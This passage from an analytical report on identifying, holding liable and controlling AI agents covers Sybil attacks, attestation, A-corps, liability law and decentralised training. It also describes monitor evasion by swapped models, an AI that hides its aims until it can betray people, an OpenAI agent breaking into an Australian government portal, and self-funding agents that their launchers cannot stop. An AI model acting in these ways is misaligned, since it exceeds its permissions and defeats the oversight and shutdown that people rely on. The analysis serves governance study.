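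Existing members could vouch for new ones instead. If a newcomer needs only five members to vouch for them, an attacker who obtains five names can use them to admit as many more as they want. Even an attacker with the weakest computer can gain extra names if the honest members don't test newcomers at the same moment. With 50 honest members, the attacker could pass the test for five members at a time, using a new name for each group, and end up with ten names.

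Douceur concluded that without a central authority over names, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. To prevent them, participants would need nearly equal resources, and everyone would have to test all the names simultaneously. He also noted that some systems that appear to have no authority rely on a hidden one, such as whoever allocates internet addresses if names depend on those addresses, or the hardware manufacturer if names depend on keys built into hardware.

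In any network of agents that check one another, a buyer might hire three watchers with different names, unaware that one operator runs them all. A network can spread out the ownership and operation of its AI systems, but it probably still needs somebody to certify that different names belong to different parties.

Some designs rely on registration fees instead. In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an identity system on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain and reported fees of less than one US dollar. Low fees are good for honest users, but if the amounts in the trading example were dollars, a cheat could make an extra $50 and buy a new name for less than $1.

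### Keys and chips

To keep one name, an agent has to prove each time it uses the name that it is the agent that earned it. It usually does this by signing messages with a private key, but anyone who copies the agent's files may also copy the key. Operators can prevent this by using a security chip that creates the key, signs messages on request and never releases the key.

Only one chip can then sign under that name, though it can sign for any number of instances that send it requests. The operator also has to decide whether to keep a backup, which would let the agent's identity survive a broken chip but would also let two machines use the same name. Operators would face the same choice under Brin's proposal in WIRED that each powerful AI keep a verifiable home in one piece of hardware.

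Hardware attestation adds evidence about which software a machine has loaded. When the machine starts, its processor hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A wholesaler can compare the signed hash with the one it expects. If the hash covers the model's weights, changing a single parameter will change the hash.

The wholesaler has to trust the manufacturer, know which hash to expect and assume that nobody has broken into the chip. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors more than once. Attestation also describes only what the machine loaded. If the agent later reads a hidden instruction on a supplier's website, its behaviour may change while the hash stays the same.

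### Proving which program ran

In December 2025, Lin and colleagues proposed Binding Agent ID, which uses mathematical proof instead of a trusted chip. They argue that an ordinary key shows who holds it but not what code is running, so a thief could use a stolen key to run a malicious program under the agent's name. In their system, the agent's identifier includes a hash of its program and another of its settings. The program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves that this exact program turned certain inputs into certain outputs. A changed program cannot produce a valid proof for the old identifier.

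Each proof also confirms the one before it, so nobody can drop, repeat or reorder steps. For example, if the purchasing agent had to check a drug's code before paying, an attacker could not drop that step.

Lin and colleagues measured how long the proofs took on a computer with an Apple M1 chip. They ran a face check on the operator, a check of the agent's settings, and three turns of a task. The programs took 73 milliseconds in total, but generating the proofs took 162 seconds, including about 38 to 40 seconds for each turn of the task. Checking the proofs was much faster, at 43 milliseconds for the first turn and 93 for the third.

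Lin and colleagues state in their technical appendix that the proof has a constant size of 150 to 250 kilobytes, but in their test it grew by about 250 kilobytes per turn and reached 1,236 kilobytes. If that growth continued, a task of 100 turns would need a 25-megabyte proof and more than an hour of computing. That delay would be acceptable for a hospital ordering medicine for the next morning but too long for an agent trading shares.

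Registering an agent on the blockchain took about 508,000 units of gas, the measure Ethereum uses to charge for computation, and updating one took about 129,000. The price of gas varies with demand. Even a small bug fix requires an update, because any change to the program changes its hash. The owner signs the update and the agent keeps its place in the registry, so the owner decides whether the new program is still the same agent.

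The biggest gap concerns the language model, which runs on another company's server. The system can prove that an answer came unaltered from that server, but not which weights produced it. The developer could replace the model, and every proof would still be valid even though the agent now made different decisions.

The face check has a gap too. The proof shows that two sets of face measurements match, but not that one of them came from a live camera. Someone who controlled the computer and had copied the stored measurements could submit them as new.

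### The four layers of ABCD

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining several kinds of evidence in a four-layer framework called ABCD, after the layers' initials.

| Layer | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | A hash of the model's weights, its version and its settings | Many agents share one model, and outsiders cannot check the hash while the agent runs |
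| Behavioural | Response times, refusal rates, typical size of trades | Ordinary changes can look like tampering |
| Cryptographic | An identifier derived from the agent's public key | Any software can use the key |
| Delegation | The owner, the agent's permissions and their time limits | The owner may be unable or unwilling to pay for damage |

Only the cryptographic layer can single out one agent, since thousands may have the same model hash. The algorithmic layer uses that hash to record which model the agent is supposed to run. But owners keep their weights private, so a trading partner can't recompute the hash to check whether the agent still runs that model. Ramil and colleagues also leave out secure hardware so the framework works on more machines. The behavioural layer therefore has to detect a swapped model on its own.

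In an invented example, a trading agent belongs to someone called Alice. Its response time has averaged 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alarm if the response time moves more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, from that average, so a rise of 30 milliseconds would not trigger it. When the response time rises to 280 milliseconds, the system alerts Alice, who cancels the agent's permission to trade.

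The example includes a useful safeguard against slow revocation. Any trade above $10,000 must wait 64 blocks on the blockchain, about 13 minutes, before it goes through. A cancellation takes about 20 blocks to become final. Alice cancels five blocks after the agent submits a $50,000 trade, so her cancellation is final at block 25 and stops the trade. If she had noticed the problem after block 44, she would have been too late.

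Ramil and colleagues prove that the behavioural layer detects a swap if the swap moves at least one monitored measure past its limit. They acknowledge that a careful attacker could stay within every limit, and they report no experiments to show how many real swaps would exceed the limits. They also rely on blockchain fees to make mass registration too expensive for attackers, which is hard to reconcile with the fees of under a dollar in AgentDID.

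### A swapped model or a routine update

Behavioural tests can show that an agent has changed, but not whether anyone was entitled to change it. An honest upgrade may alter response times, refusals and choice of suppliers more than a malicious swap does. The two differ in whether the operator declared the change, so a trading partner has to compare the test results with a signed notice of any new version.

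| | Behaviour within limits | Behaviour outside limits |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of a change | No change, or a careful swap | A swap, a slow network or a different mix of tasks |
| Signed notice of an update | A minor update | A major update, or a harmful model that the operator calls an update |

An unannounced change in behaviour is a reason to investigate, though it may have an innocent cause. A purchasing agent may refuse more orders in winter because more drugs are out of stock. With a hosted model, even the operator may not know that the developer has changed something.

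Ramil and colleagues suggest catching more swaps by monitoring more measures and setting tighter limits, but both increase false alarms. Suppose a marketplace monitors ten independent, normally distributed measures for each of 1,000 agents. With limits of three standard deviations, about 27 unchanged agents will set off an alarm each period. If operators had swapped two models and the tests caught both, only about one alarm in 15 would be real. With limits of two standard deviations, more than a third of unchanged agents would set off an alarm.

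Longer observation makes small changes easier to see. If an agent normally refuses 3% of orders, chance will typically move that figure by about 1.7 percentage points over 100 orders, which would hide a rise to 4%. Over 10,000 orders, chance moves it by only about 0.17 points, so the rise would be obvious. But a swapped agent would have handled all 10,000 orders by the time that check was complete.

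Trading partners can also test an agent directly just before a deal. Xu and colleagues add such a test because a credential describes an agent as it was when the issuer signed it. They cite the security company Trustwave's analysis of a protocol in which agents advertise their abilities on digital cards. A malicious agent could exaggerate its abilities and win most of the work without faking its identity. Their system therefore requires evidence of the agent's current context and workload, and they report delays measured in seconds.

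A dishonest operator could try to recognise the tests, answer those with the registered model, and send real orders to a cheaper one. Secret test questions that resemble ordinary orders would make this harder. Attestation would make it harder still if it covered all the software that handles the orders, including whatever chooses between models.

When an operator announces an update, the agent's trading partners still have to decide how much of its old reputation should carry over. A wholesaler could keep the agent's name and history but accept only small orders until the new version had built up its own record. This would limit the damage from a harmful model that an operator passed off as an update. It would also subject honest operators to some of the limits placed on newcomers every time they improved their agents, and some would delay security fixes to avoid those limits.

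## From identifying the agent to imposing consequences

A court can use signed logs and a full history of names and updates to identify which operator to summon. Whether the operator then pays, or behaves better beforehand because it expects to pay, depends on how likely a penalty is and how much the operator has to lose.

### When a penalty deters

An offence stops being worthwhile when

chance of being caught and identified × sanction ≥ gain.

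Suppose an operator could make £1 million by having its agents sell fake medicines. If there is a 10% chance that somebody catches and identifies the operator, the sanction has to be at least £10 million to deter the fraud. But a court can't take more than the operator has. If the operator has £2 million, including the proceeds, the expected loss is £200,000 and the fraud pays. If the chance rises to 60%, the expected loss is £1.2 million, so the same £2 million sanction is enough to deter it.

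Credentials help by raising that chance. Perhaps victims notice 60% of such frauds and investigators can trace one in six of those, which gives the original 10%. If signed credentials let investigators trace every fraud that victims notice, the chance rises to 60%. Raising it further would require victims to notice more frauds, which credentials don't help them do. Somebody also has to convince a court and collect the money, so the true chance of losing £2 million would be lower.

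The formula assumes that the operator decides by calculating expected gains and losses. Criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, which would make identification more valuable than the formula implies. It is unclear whether AI agents would respond the same way.

### Known wrongdoers who cannot pay

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described the judgement-proof problem. Someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it, even if everyone knows who they are.

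Suppose a start-up runs an agent that buys medicines and has a 2% chance each year of causing £10 million of harm. A safety check that costs £50,000 a year would remove the risk. The check is well worth buying, because it prevents £200,000 of expected harm a year. But if the start-up has only £1 million, it can't lose more than that, even if its agent is certain to be identified. The check would save it only £20,000 a year, so the start-up doesn't buy it.

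The start-up also has little reason to buy insurance, because full cover would cost at least £200,000 a year, mostly to pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

AI agents could make the problem more common. A small company can run thousands of agents cheaply, and an owner can put each risky agent into a separate company with almost no assets.

### Insurance, deposits and suspension

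One solution is to require anyone who runs such an agent to have insurance. If the insurer charges £200,000 without the safety check and almost nothing with it, the start-up will buy the check. But the insurer has to be able to estimate the risk and confirm that the check is running. Hardware attestation could help confirm that the check is running, but the risk of a new kind of agent is hard to estimate because there are no past claims. Insurers also rely on accidents happening independently. If 1,000 hospitals use agents built on the same model, one fault could produce 1,000 claims at once.

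A deposit doesn't require anyone to estimate the risk so precisely. The operator hands over money before it starts operating, and forfeits it if a court finds that its agent did harm. With £2.5 million at stake, the start-up would expect to lose £50,000 a year, just enough to make the safety check worth buying. The deposit would still cover only a quarter of the victims' losses. At 5% interest, tying it up would cost £125,000 a year, however careful the operator was, and some honest small operators couldn't afford it.

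A regulator or platform can also suspend the agent's access to a model, a market or a payment system. Suspension works quickly, and it hurts even an operator with no money if that operator was expecting future business. But it doesn't compensate anyone, and it can cut off customers who did nothing wrong.

### Who should pay for the wrong drug

A common principle in the economics of law is that whoever could have prevented a harm most cheaply should pay for it. In the case of the wrong delivery, the hospital, as the user, could have limited its agent to a single drug. The wholesaler, which deployed the sales agent, could have excluded medicines from its substitution policy. The developers of the two models could have trained them to handle similar drug names better.

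The cheapest fix depends on how common the mistake is. If a rule costs each hospital £500 in staff time and better training of the model costs the developer £5 million, a hospital should write the rule itself when it is the only one that needs it. If 20,000 hospitals need the rule, writing it would cost them £10 million in total, so the developer should fix the model. Developers also usually have more money. But a hospital that never had to pay would have less reason to check what its agent bought, and a developer can't correct copies of an open-weight model that other people are running.

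| Remedy | One central operator | Network of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Liability of the user | The hospital pays, but has no safer system to switch to | The hospital pays, and can choose a better agent next time |
| Liability of the deployer or developer | One defendant with ample funds, though a state may claim immunity | Several defendants who blame one another, some without enough money |
| Compulsory insurance | The largest losses may exceed what any insurer can cover | Insurers can compare operators, but a shared model can fail everywhere at once |
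| Forfeitable deposit | A state operator would forfeit money to itself | Effective against small operators, though it keeps some out |
| Suspension of access | Every hospital loses its purchasing agent | The hospital uses another wholesaler |

A central operator could probably pay the patient, but making the penalty change the operator's behaviour would be much harder. If the operator is the state, taxpayers fund the compensation and the officials responsible may lose nothing. Suspending the system could harm more patients than the original mistake, so a court would hesitate to do it, and the operator would know that. In the network, a regulator could suspend the wholesaler's agent the same afternoon, but if the wholesaler was small and uninsured, the patient might recover only part of the loss or need the hospital to cover the rest.

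### What the law covers in December 2026

The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes that the EU updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable, without proof of fault, for harm to people but not for lost money. JPMorgan, for example, leaves losses from an AI agent with the client.

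If the wrong delivery happened in an EU country, the patient could claim against the company that sold the hospital its purchasing agent. The patient would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court could order the company to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if the technology made one excessively difficult to prove. The hospital staff's failure to read the label wouldn't reduce what the company owed the patient. But the hospital couldn't recover the price of the vials under the directive, which doesn't cover purely financial losses.

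Free open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for that product.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue people whose negligent use of AI caused harm, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties in the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

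In April, Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. They point out that the EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't specify who is responsible when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. Ordinary law can still apply to many cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

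### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It is meant to provide both the thin identity that links an AI agent to a human and the thick identity that distinguishes the agent itself.

An A-corp would act only through a digital certificate. When the A-corp is set up, its AI manager receives a master key for signing contracts, spending money and settling lawsuits. As with the hospital's credentials, the manager can issue narrower permissions to other agents, and trading partners check them against a public registry. A valid signature binds the A-corp, which can't later argue that a subordinate agent exceeded its instructions. The law doesn't attribute unsigned acts to the A-corp.

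If the wholesaler's sales agent belonged to an A-corp, the patient could claim against that A-corp's assets without finding out which of its agents had offered the hydroxyzine.

The A-corp's human owners would have to disclose who they are, but would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could hold an owner liable for more if the owner had ordered the wrongdoing, mixed the A-corp's money with their own or left it with too little money. Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability partly to encourage people to use A-corps, and are willing to change it if experience shows that owners should pay more.

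They don't expect voluntary use to be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and buyers of illegal goods would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They therefore want the law eventually to require agents that act in public to do so through registered A-corps, and to require businesses to check. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm.

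### Would an A-corp have coherent goals?

Penalties can influence an A-corp's AI managers only if the managers want what the A-corp's money can buy. Nobody can reliably read an AI agent's goals, but Arbel and colleagues argue that doing so is unnecessary because every goal takes resources, especially computing power. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose everything, since the law would treat whatever that agent signed as the A-corp's own act.

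In one example, one copy of an AI model wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul, and another copy wants Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the master key, it might let the other copy compare taxi prices but not buy a ticket. It could grant the other copy more authority as its trust grew. Some managers will misjudge the agents they trust, and their A-corps will waste money and fail. The A-corps that survive should be those whose managers pursue consistent goals.

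Human companies work roughly like this, which makes the argument plausible, but they also show how loosely the mechanism works. They have had the same incentives for centuries and still suffer from embezzlement and feuding departments, and a company with little competition can survive both for decades.

It is also unclear whose money is at stake. An A-corp's owner can withdraw its profits or wind it up, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If its AI managers can't spend the money on their own goals, a fine mainly hurts the owner. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let successful managers spend some of the assets as a kind of salary, but most owners would probably prefer an AI they didn't have to pay.

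Competition may also favour reckless A-corps over careful ones. Suppose careful A-corps earn £40,000 a year. Reckless ones earn £100,000 but have a 5% chance each year of causing £5 million of harm, which bankrupts them. Each A-corp starts with £50,000. A reckless one can lose at most £150,000, including the year's earnings, so its expected loss is £7,500, although the expected harm is £250,000. After a year, 95% of the reckless A-corps are still in business with £150,000 each, while the careful ones have £90,000 each. If owners can replace an A-corp that fails, caution pays only when each A-corp starts with at least £1.1 million.

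An A-corp could therefore be coherent and still be reckless. Registration costs, and courts willing to pursue the owners of underfunded A-corps, would reduce the problem. Compulsory insurance or a minimum level of capital would deal with it more directly.

Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. This is evidence that models can respond to penalties described to them. The simulation doesn't test whether hundreds of agents sharing an A-corp would organise themselves around one set of goals.

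### Objections to the A-corp

One objection is that the proposal treats AI agents too much like people, because penalties work on humans through fear and frustrated desire. Arbel and colleagues reply that they assume only goal-directed behaviour. An agent that switches methods when a tool becomes expensive could also change its plans when a lawsuit would make it lose computing power. In principle, that is enough for deterrence, provided the agent notices the threat and believes it.

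Another worry is that an AI might behave well only until it was strong enough to betray people, and an A-corp would give it money in the meantime. One reply is that the AI would otherwise seek resources in less visible ways, whereas courts can monitor and confiscate an A-corp's assets. A prosperous A-corp would also have more to lose by breaking the law, and other A-corps that depended on trade would have reason to help stop it from doing so.

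These replies work best for an AI that expects the courts to survive its betrayal. An AI confident of disabling the courts would put the chance of punishment in the deterrence formula near zero, so no sanction would be large enough to deter it. Arbel and colleagues list one-off catastrophes among the objections to their proposal but don't answer that objection separately. Other A-corps might still stop the AI if they noticed in time and weren't running the same model with the same fault.

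A-corps might also come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only as it built up a good record. This reply depends on governments staying responsive to their citizens, which people who worry about gradual disempowerment doubt.

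On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight.

Air Canada's argument about its chatbot shows that the danger is real. An A-corp would have named owners, so responsibility might be clearer than it is for an anonymous agent today. But once the A-corp's assets ran out, its owners could usually refuse to pay more. Arbel and colleagues argue that punishing an owner who could not practicably have prevented the harm deters nobody. But an owner who can't make an agent safer can still decide not to run it, and is more likely to decide that if they must pay the full cost of accidents. Unlimited liability,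 or insurance for the whole loss, would partly answer the Pope's objection.

### A known operator that answered late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. No one ever disputed whose agent it was, but the government took three months to find out what had happened.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

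| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

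OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, so even an operator with all the records may not know what its agents have done. It then waited at least 29 days to tell the agency, which it did by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

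Better credentials would probably not have helped, because the agent got in through a public page that required no account or password. The EU's new product liability directive would also be little use in a similar case. It covers products that have reached the market, but according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the breach happened during training, on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The breach also caused no physical injuries.

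OpenAI eventually answered to several forums. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised and admitted that it should have responded better. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet judged the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time.

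A reporting rule needs a penalty large enough to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose an operator that reports a breach must pay £10 million, and one that hides it has a 20% chance of being caught. If the fine for hiding it is also £10 million, hiding it has an expected cost of only £2 million. The fine for hiding a breach would have to be at least £50 million, or the fine for promptly reporting one much lower. Outside monitoring would also help by raising the chance of discovery.

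Australia's government plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

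## Training, running, correcting and switching off under each design

A fine or a court order changes an AI system only if somebody can correct the system or turn it off. That depends on who trained the model, who runs it and who else has a copy. A central system has the engineering advantage at most stages from training to switching off, but it can fail for every user at once.

### Why training favours one site

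Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips has its own copy of the model, processes different text, and calculates how to adjust every parameter to predict that text better. The groups then average their adjustments, which keeps their copies identical, and move on to the next batch of text.

Averaging is quick inside a data centre, where chips in one machine can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second. Home internet connections are far too slow, as an example in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) makes clear. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. If each adjustment takes 32 bits and a connection carries 60 million bits a second, sending and receiving one full set takes

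2 × 671 billion × 32 / 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 such exchanges, so the whole run would last around 5,000 years.

Every group also has to wait for the slowest one. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) mention in *Agora* that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, although it ran on 16,384 chips under one company's control. A company can swap in a spare chip and restart from a saved copy, but volunteers may disconnect every few minutes, and some may never come back.

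In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the total change. At 500 steps, this cuts the traffic 500-fold with a small loss of quality, and would reduce the 5,000 years to ten. Compressing the adjustments cuts the traffic further.

The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so each extra site adds less than the one before. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as a centralised run of the same quality.

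### The largest runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest model trained this way as of March, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens of training text. Participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each participant saved whatever it left out and added it to the next round's changes. Each change sent took 14 bits (2 for its value and 12 for its position) instead of the uncompressed 32, so compression reduced the data by a factor of 64 × 32/14, or about 146. Exchanging every 30 steps instead of every step brought the total reduction in traffic to about 4,400-fold.

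A common rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens, puts the computing used to train Covenant-72B at about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimated for the largest models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4. The leading companies have probably moved further ahead since, because their training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, a conventional model Meta released in 2023.

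Training runs over the internet have been growing faster than leading runs, at about 20-fold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model of GPT-4's generation in about 100 days. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could train a leading model today, but Bitcoin pays its participants well. Governments that regulate AI by watching large data centres therefore probably have several years before they miss a leading model, though they may already miss smaller ones.

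Training in many places doesn't necessarily disperse control. A company that links several data centres, as some leading developers already do, still owns everything. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from a community that trains a model with no central point of control.

Even the community training runs have central parts. In Covenant-72B, a validator tested the participants' contributions and decided which ones counted, and each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few individuals own. Pluralis, the company behind *Agora*, used mostly consumer hardware from 330 contributors to train a smaller model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days, at 63% of a data centre's efficiency. Each contributor held only one of the model's seven parts. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever had all the weights, but one service,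 the Authorizer, decided who could join, so a court that wanted to stop the run could start there.

### One agent or a team

Once trained, a model can work as a single agent or as a team of agents that divide a job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

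In a centrally coordinated team, one agent hands out the work, checks the results and combines them. In a peer-coordinated team, all the agents discuss the job until they agree. Independent agents never communicate, and their answers are simply joined together. The researchers also tried a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

The table shows how often a single agent succeeded, and how much higher or lower the teams' success rates were in relative terms.

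| Task | Single agent | Central coordinator | Peer discussion | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

On a sixth set of tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands, independent agents did 1.7% better than a single agent, while centrally coordinated teams did 19.2% worse. Across all the tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

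Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes three short steps, each dependent on the one before. One team assigned an agent to look up the recipe, which an agent working alone could do instantly, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

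Teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Models have improved considerably since, so a single agent is probably the better choice for more jobs now. The 45% figure is only a rough guide, because the formula behind it explained 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to, and two of the six task sets used only 20 tasks per configuration.

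Mistakes also spread differently under each design. The researchers used the agents' logs to estimate the extra work caused by failures of coordination, counting a single agent as 1. Central coordination scored 4.4, the hybrid 5.1, peer discussion 7.8 and independent agents 17.2. A coordinator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, whereas nobody checks the work of independent agents. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did, much less than these scores might suggest, and the scores did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues had allowed for efficiency and other measures.

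To match a single agent's performance, a centrally coordinated team also needed about 3.9 times as many tokens, and a peer-coordinated team about 3.6 times as many. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a later study of teams building web applications, found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination used more tokens than the extra agents saved. This result is about token use, so it doesn't show that teams of eight built better applications.

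Coordination inside a team is separate from ownership. The researchers chose the models and wrote the instructions for every team, including the teams of peers. A single state project could organise its agents as peers, and one hospital in a market of many firms could run a team with a strict coordinator. A coordinator catches mistakes because it can see and overrule the other agents' work. In the case of the wrong delivery, no agent had the right to do this across the hospital, the wholesaler and the courier, and the three companies would have had to agree to give one agent that right.

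### One patch for everyone

If a hosted model confuses hydralazine with hydroxyzine, its developer can correct it once, and every hospital that uses it gets the fix the same day. Hospitals that run their own copies each have to install the fix. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have copies, and each month 30% of those that still have the flaw install the fix. After six months, about 118 would still have the flaw. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Its victims included British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

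A developer can spread a mistake just as quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and made it so flattering that it praised plainly bad ideas. OpenAI could withdraw the update for every user, and began doing so within days. Reversing an update doesn't always undo the damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

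Separate systems may fail just as often overall as a shared one, but they are less likely to all fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals uses a purchasing agent that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. An average of ten agents a day will fail under either design. If the hospitals run separate systems that fail independently, the number will rarely exceed 20, and hospitals with working agents can help the others. If they share one system, all 1,000 agents will fail together on about one day in 100, and none will fail on the other days.

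A central developer serving 1,000 hospitals can reduce the danger of a faulty update by trying it at ten of them first. That would catch an obvious fault. But if the fault affects one order in 10,000 and each hospital places 100 orders a day, a one-day trial has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A longer trial would find more faults, but the other 990 hospitals would have to wait longer for the update to fix the old flaw.

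Dispersed copies of a model protect against a common failure only if the copies differ. If a thousand hospitals downloaded the same open-weight model, they would all share its faults, as they would with a central system, but those faults could not be repaired as quickly.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The developer of a hosted model can stop every instance by turning off the servers. An open-weight model is a file that other people have already copied. The developer can delete the original and withdraw the licence, but people can keep running their copies without permission or an internet connection. A stolen copy of a hosted model is equally hard to get back.

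Nobody has a full list of who holds a model's weights, so a developer can't trace every holder the way a carmaker traces the owners of a faulty car through registration records. Many of the copies also change. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, note that altered versions appear within days of a release, and that one person with a single graphics chip can change how a model behaves without any cloud company knowing. Even if the developer could contact every holder, some would have versions it had never seen.

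Authorities can still make a dangerous model harder to use. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, so most people would have to rent a server to run it. A court could order cloud companies to stop hosting the model and websites to remove it. Such orders work much less well for small models. Hu and Rong give the example of a compressed 27-billion-parameter model running on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer.

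### The governance vacuum

Hu and Rong are most concerned about AI systems that nobody can control, a condition they call the governance vacuum. Laws on AI assume that authorities can find a responsible party, and that instructing or punishing that party will change what the system does. If an anonymous person launches an agent, authorities may be unable to find a responsible party, which they call an accountability gap. They call it an incapacitation gap when the responsible party is known but can't alter or stop the system.

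The main example given of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a non-AI program on the Ethereum blockchain that pools people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the program kept running because nobody could change or delete it.

An AI agent could reach a similar position by running an open-weight model on machines rented through an open market, inside sealed hardware that even the machines' owners can't look into. It could pay the rent from its own cryptocurrency wallet. Hu and Rong say that an experiment called Spore.fun already works this way. Its agents issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and launch new agents, and they have produced five generations. According to Hu and Rong, the people who launched the first agents can't inspect them, seize their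 money or stop them.

But authorities can also put pressure on the businesses that a system depends on. Hu and Rong cite research showing that sanctions sharply reduced the use of Tornado Cash because intermediaries complied with them. An AI agent is more exposed to such pressure because it needs powerful chips that somebody owns. The owner can unplug a machine even if they can't see what it is running. The agent would survive only if it had a backup and enough money to rent another machine elsewhere.

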